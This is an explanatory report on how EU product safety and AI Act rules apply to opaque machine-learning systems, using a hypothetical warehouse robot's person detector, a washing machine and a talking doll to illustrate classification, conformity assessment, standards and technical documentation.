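# Opaque AI systems and product safety: requirements for transparency, robustness, accountability and human oversight

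## How product safety law works and why opaque AI strains it

Product safety law governs what a maker must do before selling a product and what must happen if the product turns out to be dangerous. In the European Union, it covers toys, cosmetics, lifts, medical devices, industrial robots and many other products. It assumes that a maker can foresee how a product will behave and that, after an accident, somebody can find out why it failed.

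Many AI systems fit these assumptions badly. Their developers use a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs match a collection of examples, rather than writing out the rules by which the system works. Afterwards, often nobody, including the developers, can explain in ordinary terms why a particular input led to a particular output. This difficulty of tracing how an AI system reached an output, even with full access to the system, is called opacity or the black-box effect. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed requirements for transparency, robustness, accountability and human oversight to address it in its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Most of these ideas have since gone into the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, though the EU has postponed the rules for the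 riskiest systems the Act permits.

### A robot behind a light curtain

A hypothetical warehouse robot can illustrate the steps of EU product safety law. The robot carries pallets and is heavy enough to crush someone. Its older version works inside a fence with one opening, which is guarded by a light curtain, a row of infrared beams between two posts. The entire safety rule, which anyone can understand, is that a switch cuts the power to the robot's wheels when anything interrupts a beam.

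The maker starts with a risk assessment, working out before sale how the product could hurt people. The assessment has to cover the intended use, other foreseeable uses and, for machinery, misuse that a maker could reasonably expect. The European Commission noted that makers draw on past use of the same type of product, accident investigations and knowledge of human behaviour. The list of risks for the curtain is short. A worker might crawl under the lowest beam, or bypass the switch with a piece of wire because the robot keeps stopping. The posts might also stand too close to the robot. If people walk at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes half a second to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from anywhere the robot can reach.

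The law then sets essential requirements, which state in general terms what a product must achieve without prescribing a technique. The Machinery Directive, for instance, requires that a fault in the control system's software must not lead to a hazardous situation. Technical standards supply the detail. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, which is a type of European technical standard, is presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that the product meets the law without the help of that presumption.

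Light curtains have long had standards, but newer technology has to wait for its own. The Commission estimates that a standard takes six years on average, and an October 2026 proposal aims to cut this to four (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). In some fields, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies do not deliver. Ashton's briefing for the European Parliament, *European product act* (2026), describes a June 2026 political deal that extends this power to more product laws. The deal limits the power to 48 months and lets the Commission skip a request to the standards bodies only as a last resort.

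The conformity assessment then checks whether the robot meets the requirements. Depending on the product, the maker does this in-house or hires a notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to do it. A tester can block every beam in turn, time the stop, and cut a cable to see whether that also stops the robot. An afternoon is probably enough for these tests, which leave little about the curtain's behaviour unknown. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the machine. The mark is the maker's own statement of compliance, not a government approval. According to *EU product rules overhaul*, an overview by the law firm CMS, the New Legislative Framework governs conformity assessment and CE marking, while the Market Surveillance Regulation governs enforcement for non-food products.

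Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal, inspect only a small number of them. According to Ashton, they checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and the Commission still calls the level "insufficient". When authorities targeted toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces in 2025, they found 55% non-compliant, and laboratory tests put the share of dangerous products at 84%. They chose those goods because they expected problems, so the figures do not apply to products in general. Orgalim, an association of Europe's technology industries, observes that national authorities concentrate on consumer goods. They may therefore be even less likely to inspect a warehouse robot. Because checks are so limited, the system relies heavily on the maker's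 own work before sale.

A maker who later learns of a danger must immediately inform the authorities and act on it, if necessary by recalling the product. If someone gets hurt anyway, liability law determines who pays. EU product liability is strict, meaning that the maker owes compensation for harm caused by a defective product even if the maker was not careless. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. National laws also allow claims based on fault, for which the victim must show that somebody did something wrong. Such proof is manageable with the light curtain. An investigator can open the cabinet, find a switch whose contacts have fused, and show that the robot kept its power while a person stood in the beam.

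### The same robot with a learned detector

The warehouse owner wants people and robots to share the aisles, so the maker removes the fence and fits the robot with a camera and a learned person detector. The detector is a program that has used many labelled examples to develop its own way of telling whether a picture contains a person. It gives each camera frame a score between 0 and 1, and the robot stops if the score is above a threshold such as 0.5. In some respects this protects people better than the curtain did, because the camera goes wherever the robot goes, including places that no fence could close off.

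The law has not changed, since the framework is technology neutral, as the European Commission pointed out, but the work at each step has changed a good deal. For the risk assessment, the manufacturer can still list situations such as a person crouching, a person half hidden by boxes, or a dim aisle. But it cannot tell from the design what the detector will do in them, because no part of the design states what a person looks like. The essential requirement about software faults also becomes hard to interpret. Suppose the detector misses a worker who is kneeling to pick up a label, even though the program ran exactly as its developers built it and no line of code is wrong. It is unclear whether this is a "fault" in the sense that the drafters of the Machinery Directive had in mind.

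Six years is a long time to wait for a standard when developers may retrain a model within weeks or months. A tester can check every beam of a light curtain but can test an AI system on only a sample of scenes, yet the robot carries the same CE mark in either case.

Recall, unlike the other steps, might get easier, because a connected robot can receive a correction overnight. The European Commission had a precedent from 2017, when a smartphone maker sent out a software update that cut the battery capacity of recalled phones to zero so that people would stop using them. But switching a product off is simpler than repairing it. To repair the detector, the maker would retrain it with more pictures of kneeling people, and the new version may do worse in scenes where the old one did well.

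### What makes a system hard to understand

People call AI systems opaque for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three. A company may keep its model and data secret. People with access may lack the expertise to understand them. Learned models may also be too large, and work too differently from human reasoning, for even an expert to follow.

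A duty to disclose solves the problem of secrecy, but it completely solves little else. If the robot's maker has to hand over the detector, the training pictures and the test results, a warehouse manager who receives them is hardly better off than before, because he lacks the expertise to understand them. A market surveillance authority could hire or train people who have that expertise, but money and training don't solve the problem of scale. An expert with the complete detector can inspect every number in it and rerun the frame in which it missed the worker as often as she likes, but she still lacks an account of the calculation that is both correct and short enough to grasp. Disclosure does help her somewhat, because she can experiment by brightening the picture or removing the box from the worker's arms and watching when the score rises.

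It is less settled how deep this difficulty goes. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell and distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it, but it has too many connections to make this feasible or the next version arrives before the review is finished. It is opaque in principle when no user or developer is in a position to understand it. They consider virtually every model that has learned from large datasets opaque in both senses. Their claim about opacity in practice is hard to contest. To support the claim about opacity in principle, they argue that such a system has settled part of its own program without human oversight, and that people may not know which parts came from them and which from the data. This explains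 why nobody understands the model at the outset, but it does not show that nobody could come to understand it later. The difference matters to a legislator because a duty to explain a model is pointless if nobody can ever understand it, but may be worth the expense if understanding it is only difficult.

Burrell's reasons concern a model at one moment. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines a further problem that arises when a model is updated. Experts cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous version on the same input. A forklift driver who has learned over a year that the robot stops three metres away from him may find after an update that it stops at one metre. His expectation was correct for the old version. Ferrario and Hatherley trace the problem to three possible gaps. The developer may never have recorded the change in usable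 form, the user may be unable to get the record in time, or the user may have the record but be unable to make sense of it.

Duties to disclose and to keep records can close the gaps in access and recording, respectively, but they don't make the records usable by a forklift driver, and more disclosure may make that problem worse. Notices about every update would swamp users with trivia, as Ferrario and Hatherley argue, while silence would leave them relying on outdated habits, and a ban on updates would leave the system poorly suited to its surroundings as they change. They propose thresholds so that users are told only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. This seems sensible, but it assumes that someone has measured the change in behaviour.

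EU law already has one threshold, the substantial modification. Under the AI Act, this is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. It triggers a new conformity assessment. Many updates fall below this threshold but still change what users should expect. The New Legislative Framework is poorly suited to these updates because it focuses on when a product first reaches the market. Ashton reports this weakness for repaired and recycled goods, and it also applies to a detector that changes every few months.

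### What the Commission proposed in 2020

In the safety chapter of its report, the European Commission wrote that AI-based products can be opaque to varying degrees, depending on the method behind them, and that this can make their decision-making difficult to trace. It said that people may not need to follow every step, but must be able to understand how the system reached its decisions, especially in critical domains. Existing product safety law did not explicitly address this risk, so the Commission considered it necessary to look at requirements for transparency of algorithms, robustness, accountability and, where relevant, human oversight and unbiased outcomes. It also raised the possibility of requiring developers to disclose design data after accidents.

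Its main reason for all this was that authorities would need to trace responsibility after an AI system caused harm. Ex-post enforcement, which covers the investigations, recalls, fines and compensation that follow harm, depends on features that the maker has to build in beforehand, such as logging. Ex-ante requirements, which a maker must meet before selling the product, therefore support enforcement as well as the more obvious aim of preventing accidents.

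Of the requirements on the list, only transparency reduces opacity. Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably despite errors, unusual inputs and changed conditions. It makes opacity matter less, because a detector that rarely misses anyone leaves investigators fewer failures to explain. Human oversight lets a person catch what the maker failed to foresee, and accountability settles who has to answer for the result. A maker could do well on robustness, oversight and accountability with a detector that nobody understands. The Commission did not discuss whether that would be good enough.

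An AI product can be opaque from the start, even if it never changes after sale. The European Commission's report suggested that opacity may result from the ability of AI systems to improve by learning from experience, which could be misread to mean that they keep learning once customers have them. A footnote in the report explains that "self-learning" mostly refers to learning during training, and that systems normally stop learning once training has ended, especially in health care.

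According to another footnote, the list comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published in 2019. These non-binding guidelines contained seven requirements, which Ferrario and Hatherley list. In short, they are human control, safety and reliability, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal well-being, and accountability. The opacity passage took over five of them, leaving out privacy and data governance as well as societal well-being. This origin may explain why the passage includes "unbiased outcomes" among the remedies for opacity, although a biased system can be easy to understand.

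The report listed opacity among several concerns, and the others would exist without it. Connectivity was the problem with a children's smartwatch that Iceland notified to the EU's alert system. The watch did the child no direct harm, but its weak security could let strangers track or contact the wearer. Autonomy means that a product acts without step-by-step instructions, so its maker may be unable to determine every outcome in advance. A robot that plans its own route by a few published rules is autonomous without being opaque. Data dependency means that a product's safety depends on the data used to build it. The European Commission mentioned fruit-picking robots that classify correctly more than 90% of the time but could still injure a person or an animal because of a shortcoming in their datasets. Complexity arises when parts from many suppliers influence one another, which can also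 happen in the robot behind the light curtain.

The Commission found that existing law partly addressed complexity, because the risk assessment must take account of foreseeable interaction with other devices. It found no explicit rules on opacity, faulty data or human oversight of self-learning products. Opacity also makes the other problems harder to tell apart. When the robot fails to stop, the people in the aisle cannot tell by watching it whether an intruder tampered with the detector, its training data had a gap or another component sent it a bad signal.

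### Where opacity does its damage

Opacity first makes hazards harder to foresee. A maker who knows of a weakness can design around it, or at least warn customers to keep the aisles lit. Wood and Rebera give the example of an opaque object detector that flags possible threats for security services. Its users may not know which mistakes it could make or what would trigger them, so they cannot set sensible limits on where to deploy it. A false alarm need not hurt anyone if a person reviews the footage after each alarm, but a weapon that uses the same detector to engage targets by itself lacks that protection. The warehouse robot is a harder case in this respect, because its dangerous error is a missed detection rather than a false alarm, and a missed detection raises no alarm for anyone to review.

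Testing could make up for poor foresight if it covered enough cases. A light curtain with thirty beams can be tested by blocking each beam in turn. But a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, but the rest are still far too many to test. Engineers routinely test only a sample of cases, usually with good reason. Someone who understands a bridge, for example, can load it to the maximum and draw conclusions about every lighter load. Nobody knows which scenes an opaque detector will process alike, so a successful test with a standing worker gives limited assurance that it will detect a kneeling one.

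After an accident, the robot's records may show that the score was 0.31 and the wheels kept turning, but not why. The cause could be the dim light, the box in the worker's arms, a gap in the training pictures or last month's update. Each would need a different correction, and a different company might be responsible. Makers also rely on accident investigations when they assess the risks of the next product, and they can learn little from an accident they cannot explain.

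Victims must prove fault, though they are the people least equipped to do so. The European Commission expected that they might find the necessary expertise prohibitively expensive, and that they might not get access to the algorithm and the data without the cooperation of the party they hold responsible. It also considered it unclear how anyone could prove the fault of an AI that acts autonomously. Under strict liability, the injured worker does not have to prove fault, but she must still show that the detector was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Unless the law eases that burden, she may need the explanation that the investigators could not find.

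## Finding which rules apply and who is responsible

The AI Act reserves its detailed requirements on data, documentation, logging, robustness and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, the category just below banned practices. Much of what the robot's maker must do therefore depends on whether the person detector is high-risk. In July 2026, before these requirements applied, the EU changed both the classification and the timetable.

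The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's requirements for both classes of high-risk AI system. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The EU delayed the requirements because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

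A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline may also keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives makers of learned systems a reason not to improve a weak detector, because an improvement might end the exemption. The AI Omnibus leaves open whether retraining on new pictures counts as a significant change.

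### Four questions for the maker

To find out whether Annex I makes its AI system high-risk, a maker has to work through four questions.

1. Is it an AI system at all? The AI Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, decisions or similar outputs. It leaves out software that only carries out rules people wrote, so the light curtain falls outside the Act and the learned detector falls inside it.
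2. Is the system a safety component of a product, or a regulated product in its own right? The detector is part of a robot, whereas a program that looks for tumours in scans can be a medical device by itself.
3. Does product law require an outside body to assess the product? The answer can be yes even if the law excuses makers who follow harmonised standards. It is no if the only reason for the outside assessment has nothing to do with health and safety, as with radio interference.
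4. Does that product law appear in Section A or Section B of Annex I? The AI Act applies directly to high-risk systems in Section A products. Only a few of its provisions apply to Section B products, which include cars and aircraft, and the EU has to write the AI requirements into the law for each sector.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the system is not high-risk, at least by this route, though ordinary product safety law still applies. The classification is fairly predictable because it depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment, which a maker can usually look up. But legislators mostly decided which products need one based on how dangerous they were without AI, so a learned system that makes a formerly harmless product dangerous can fall outside the high-risk class.

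### What counts as a safety component

Under the original AI Act, a component was a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangered people or property. The Act did not define a safety function. Under the AI Omnibus, which keeps both tests, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law, the provider determines that purpose. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

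The amending articles, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents in readable form, also exclude from the definition of a safety component any AI system that serves only non-safety purposes, such as convenience, efficiency, better performance or quality control. But if the system's failure would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component whatever its purpose. This exception omits property, which the general definition includes. It therefore seems unclear whether an efficiency program is a safety component if its failure could flood a flat without hurting anyone.

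To justify narrowing the wording, the legislators argue that providers could not tell whether the old version covered them, and that it risked covering systems that posed little danger. Their concern is reasonable. A program that decides when the robot should recharge would gain little from the full set of high-risk requirements, and meeting them would leave its maker less time for the detector. Authorities and assessment bodies, already behind schedule, would also have to divide their attention among more systems.

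The weakness is that makers describe their own products, so they might word the description to avoid the rules. Suppose the robot's maker markets the detector as a "traffic-flow optimiser" that spares the warehouse unnecessary stops, making its stated purpose efficiency. The dangerous-failure test should still cover the detector, because the robot can crush a worker if the detector misses her, however the software is marketed. An authority that disputes the classification can base its argument on how the machine works.

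But the maker applies the test first, and its answer may go unchecked until someone gets hurt. A provider who decides that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk must document the reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The AI Act places no such duties on a maker who decides that a component is not a safety component. The reasoning should appear in the ordinary risk assessment, but authorities read few of those.

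The words "failure or malfunctioning" raise the same doubt as "fault" in the Machinery Directive. A court would probably still call a missed detection a failure, because the test is about danger rather than broken code. No court will have to decide this until the rules apply.

Makers can also fit a conventional laser scanner that cuts the robot's power whenever anything comes too close, and use the camera only to plan smoother routes. The robot then still stops if the camera fails, so the camera is probably not a safety component. This is a legitimate way to avoid the rules for safety components, because the workers' safety depends on a device that people understand.

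### A robot, a washing machine and a talking doll

The robot's detector is an AI system, and it is a safety component under both tests. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety.

It is less clear whether the robot needs an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires one for machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The detector stops learning before the maker sells it, so the maker could argue that it does not evolve. But "self-evolving" would cover the detector if the term can refer to learning during training, as "self-learning" mostly did in the Commission's 2020 report. If the maker's argument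 succeeded, and no other entry on the Regulation's list of products needing special assessment covered the robot, the detector would not be high-risk.

If the detector is high-risk, its requirements will come from machinery law. The AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid possible overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the whole machine. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power from Parliament and the Council, either of which can object. The additions must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by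 2 August 2028.

The legislators asked for a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act, which leaves the Commission some discretion. EUROGIP accepts that the aim was to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but thinks the result will depend on the delegated acts.

In the meantime, the robot must comply with the Machinery Directive and then with the Machinery Regulation that replaces it. Both require the maker to assess risks and build a machine that does not hit people. Detailed law on matters specific to learned systems, such as the quality of the training images, will not apply until 2028. However, the maker may follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act once the Commission has cited them. These standards will give a presumption of conformity with the corresponding machinery requirements until machinery law has its own AI standards.

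A household washing machine might use a machine-learning program to improve efficiency by estimating the load and choosing the water, temperature and spin speed. If a separate thermostat limits the heat and a mechanical lock holds the door, the worst result of a program failure is badly washed clothes, so the program is not a safety component. It would become one if it also decided when to unlock the door, because a mistake could expose someone's arm to a spinning drum.

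Even then the program would not be high-risk, because EU law lets makers of household appliances assess electrical safety themselves. A machine with Wi-Fi may need assessment by a notified body if its maker does not follow the radio standards, but an assessment required only for radio interference would not make the program high-risk. The law on electrical appliances would still apply, as would the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers dangers to consumers that no more specific law addresses and directs makers to consider a product's learning and predictive functions. Neither law contains anything as specific as the AI Act's requirements on training data or human oversight.

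A doll that answers children's questions with a language model is harder to classify. Its purpose is entertainment, so it fulfils no safety function, but its failure could be dangerous if it told a child that button batteries were sweets. Harm would occur only if the child acted on the advice, but toy makers have always had to allow for how children behave.

Toy law lets the maker do the assessment alone only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant hazards. Traditional toy standards cover hazards such as small parts, flammability and chemicals, not conversation, so the doll probably needs assessment by a notified body. Toys remain in Section A, so if the doll is high-risk, the AI Act will apply to it directly from August 2028, whereas the robot gets its requirements indirectly.

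Medical devices also remain in Section A under the AI Omnibus, whose recitals name both of the EU's medical device regulations as examples. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate revision of those regulations that would move them to Section B, but the AI Omnibus did not make that change. Much diagnostic software must be assessed by a notified body, so diagnostic software that uses machine learning will often be high-risk.

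By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify by delegated act where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act. The Commission may then limit the duplicate requirements for makers of products covered by that law, provided that overall protection does not fall.

### Who has to comply

For high-risk systems in Section A products, most duties fall on the provider. If a manufacturer sells a product with an AI safety component under its own name, the AI Act treats the manufacturer as the provider of that component, even if it bought the software elsewhere. The doll's maker would therefore have to show that a language model trained by another company met the requirements.

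The maker can do this only with the supplier's help. The AI Act therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the maker needs, and the AI Omnibus makes a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, which can serve many different tasks, as a language model can. A doll maker who uses a volunteer's free, open-source speech recogniser therefore has no right to the volunteer's help. The developer of a freely downloadable language model is not exempt, but it is hard to see how the two would reach an agreement if the maker downloads the model without contacting the developer.

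Deployers, who use an AI system in the course of their work, have lighter duties. A hospital with a high-risk diagnostic system must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, watch how the system performs, keep its logs and report problems to the provider. A family that buys the doll is not a deployer, because the AI Act exempts personal use.

The warehouse owner deploys the robot, but the move to Section B removes the AI Act's deployer duties from machinery. Those duties are neither among the few provisions that apply to Section B products nor among those the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. The owner's obligations come instead from workplace safety law, which requires employers to assess the risks of their equipment and train their workers. Labour inspectors know that law well, and it may protect workers just as effectively. But it was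 not designed for equipment whose behaviour can change overnight, so protecting workers will depend more on the robot's instructions.

Responsibility can also pass to a new provider. Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts their own name on it, or turns an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use becomes its provider. The AI Omnibus, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's edition, specifies that the original provider must then, where relevant, give the new one adequate technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and access for testing.

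The original provider does not owe the buyer documents or other help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that sold software for sorting holiday photographs and never meant it to protect workers. However, providers can easily add such a sentence to every licence. A buyer who ignores it takes on all the duties of a provider without the documents needed to fulfil them. If the model is opaque, those documents may be the only evidence of how it behaves under stress.

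Under machinery law, anyone who substantially modifies a machine becomes its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough that the machine needs further protective measures. The rule seems to have been written with mechanical changes in mind. Suppose a contractor retrains the robot's detector on pictures from one warehouse, where everybody wears a reflective vest. The new version recognises vests better but may recognise visitors in dark coats worse. Whether the contractor has become the manufacturer depends on whether the risk rose, which the contractor can find out only by testing both versions. Without that test, the contractor may honestly believe that nothing important has changed.

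These roles determine who must comply with the safety rules. Liability law decides separately who compensates an injured worker.

### Assessing the company and the product

A provider of a high-risk system must have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, handling data and reporting incidents. The procedures must also state who in the company is responsible for what. Because nobody can test a learned detector in every scene, the law sets requirements for how the company works as well as for the product. This is sensible, but careful procedures are only indirect evidence that a product is safe. A company can follow all its procedures and still build a detector that misses kneeling people, if no procedure led anyone to photograph them.

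For Section A products, the conformity assessment follows the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let the maker choose between a notified body and self-assessment. The AI Omnibus preserves that choice, and its recitals state that a high-risk component does not automatically require a notified body. But the maker may self-assess only after following harmonised standards for all the relevant product requirements, and either harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications for all the AI Act's technical requirements.

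A maker who must use a notified body, or chooses to, needs one authorised to assess the kind of AI in the product. The AI Omnibus introduces codes specifying which kinds a body may assess, with separate entries for images and video, text, audio, structured data and generative AI. A body authorised only for structured data could not approve a camera-based detector. Where the product law allows a single application, bodies that already assess Section A products can use it to cover both that law and the AI Act.

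They can also assess high-risk AI for an interim period of 18 months from 27 July 2026, if an authority has already checked that they meet certain conditions. They must apply for full authorisation by 28 January 2028. The interim period ends about six months before the requirements for these products begin to apply. It helps makers who want an early assessment, but the queue in the summer of 2028 will depend on how many bodies have full authorisation by then.

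### The missing standards

The option to self-assess has little practical value until the standards exist. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021 and published the first standard supporting the AI Act in 2026.

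That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements and guidance for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October 2026, and since 14 October it has given a presumption of conformity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

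The European Commission had ruled out an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, because its aims and its idea of risk differ from those of the AI Act. Companies that had already bought certificates under that standard may find them useful for organising their work, but the certificates give no presumption of conformity with the Act.

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work but not the technical requirements for the AI system itself, so following it is not enough to allow self-assessment. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, shows that the standards that could allow it were still drafts in July 2026. They included those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets. The standard that the robot's maker would probably want most, on measuring the accuracy of computer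 vision systems, was also unfinished. Unless the remaining standards are ready in time, makers of Section A products with high-risk AI will need notified bodies from August 2028, even though the recitals state that nothing forces them to use one.

About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, so the delay does not come from neglect by the Commission. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In reply to a later inquiry, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay but was not then planning common specifications. It might issue guidance instead. Guidance would help a provider understand its duties, but it would not give a presumption of conformity or permit self-assessment.

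Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission's October 2026 proposal for faster standard-setting would replace the general law on European standards. The proposal still has to pass through the legislative process, so it will probably do little to speed up the standards that makers need by 2028.

### Who writes the standards

The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not give a number. A standard for person detectors might set a maximum rate of missed people, or it might prescribe a test and let the maker choose the rate. Either choice affects how much danger warehouse workers have to accept, and engineering knowledge alone is not enough to make it. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, argue that the EU has strong reasons to delegate such detailed rules to private bodies, but that the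 rules are too political for it to give up control.

According to the European Commission, once a provider has followed a cited standard, the burden is on public authorities to prove that its system does not conform. If the standard prescribed a weak test for person detectors, an authority would have to show that a particular detector broke the law even though it had passed the test, which would be difficult with a system whose errors nobody can fully explain.

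In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration. It argued that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not see who wrote the standards. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings published.

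The European Commission replied that its officials attend the meetings as observers, and that it examines each finished standard before citing it. It also mentioned a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is evidence against the charge of dominance, but outsiders cannot easily check it. The committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, and even the Commission has no record of their other affiliations. A head count is also a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay an expert to attend every meeting, while a charity may struggle to cover the cost. The EU does fund some of the weaker participants, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, which receives on average €366,000 a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

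The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. She nevertheless urged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions.

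Her criticism was therefore milder than the complaint, and it leaves the main problem unresolved. A final review can catch a standard that contradicts the AI Act, but the Commission says it has no power to interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements. Where the Act demands only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, many different error rates could meet that requirement. The choice is then largely up to a committee whose members' employers the public cannot look up.

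## Documenting the system and opening it to inspection

The maker has to document its detector's actual error rate, whatever rate a standard eventually allows, and someone outside the company has to be able to check it. Under the AI Act, authorities and notified bodies receive a detailed technical file, deployers receive instructions, and the public receives very little information.

The example below assumes that the Commission's delegated act for the warehouse robot will keep the AI Act's wording on documentation largely unchanged, though it does not have to.

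### The technical file

A provider has to prepare the file before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The file is meant to show that the system complies and to give authorities and notified bodies what they need to judge this, according to the European Commission's *Article 11*, part of an online edition of the AI Act. The doll's maker can combine the AI documentation and the papers that toy law requires in one file. Since the AI Omnibus, small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps" may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up and notified bodies have to accept.

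The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. They include the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and labelling of the training data, signed and dated test reports, the system's limits, any changes planned in advance, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. A provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail what it did instead. Most of the standards are unfinished, so this description may be the longest entry in many files.

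A provider could write something under every heading without giving an inspector anything to check. The table shows two versions of each of five entries for the robot, using invented figures.

| Entry | Checkable version | Empty version |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Stops a pallet robot travelling at up to 1.5 metres per second when an adult is in its path, indoors, in aisles lit to at least 100 lux (about as bright as a stairwell) | Detects people in warehouse environments |
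| Training data | 200,000 images from six warehouses; 1,100 show a person kneeling, and all but 90 of these people wear a reflective vest | A large and diverse dataset |
| Error rates | People missed in 10,000 test runs: 9 of 9,400 standing, 24 of 400 kneeling, 17 of 200 half hidden by boxes | 99.5% accurate |
| Known limits | Misses one standing person in five below 100 lux; not tested with children or wheelchair users | Performance may vary with conditions |
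| Planned changes | Retraining every three months; a new version goes out only if it does no worse in any of the three test conditions | Continuous improvement through updates |

Both error-rate entries describe the same tests. The detector missed 50 people in 10,000 runs, so "99.5% accurate" is true, but it missed 6% of the kneeling workers and only about 0.1% of the standing ones. The average hides this sixtyfold difference. If the maker added 90,000 more runs with standing people, and the detector missed them at the same rate as before, the overall accuracy would rise to nearly 99.9% without any change to the detector, and kneeling workers would be no safer.

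An inspector can try to disprove the longer entry, for example by placing mannequins behind boxes in a warehouse of her choosing and running the test 200 times. The maker recorded 17 misses in 200 runs, so the true miss rate for such scenes is probably between about 5% and 13%. If she counts 40 misses, either the maker's figure is wrong or its boxes hid less of the body than hers did, and she knows to ask which. The entry also needs a definition of a miss. A detector that fails to detect a worker in one frame but detects her in the next does no harm, so it makes sense to count only runs in which the robot failed to brake in time.

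The documentation rules set no maximum miss rate, and recording a rate of 6% does not make it acceptable. But the rules do make it harder for the maker to claim later that it didn't know the rate, because a named person has signed the figure.

The maker has a reason to keep the entry on planned changes vague, because changes covered by the original conformity assessment don't need a new one. A maker who writes "continuous improvement" may hope to retrain the detector for years without another assessment. An authority could fairly reply that a change can't be assessed unless it has been described. Annex IV supports this reply, since it requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of how the system will stay compliant. With the longer entry, the maker commits to a test that a new version can fail.

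Documentation makes up a good part of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the articles on these systems into 87 requirements. Four raters classed 27 of them as directly addressing a risk specific to AI, such as biased data or automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output when one should not), 40 as concerning the company's processes, and 20 as concerning documentation. Of the 16 requirements in the article on instructions for deployers, 14 were about documentation. The raters were AI specialists from one organisation, and they agreed least about which requirements counted as risk-related, so the exact split is uncertain.

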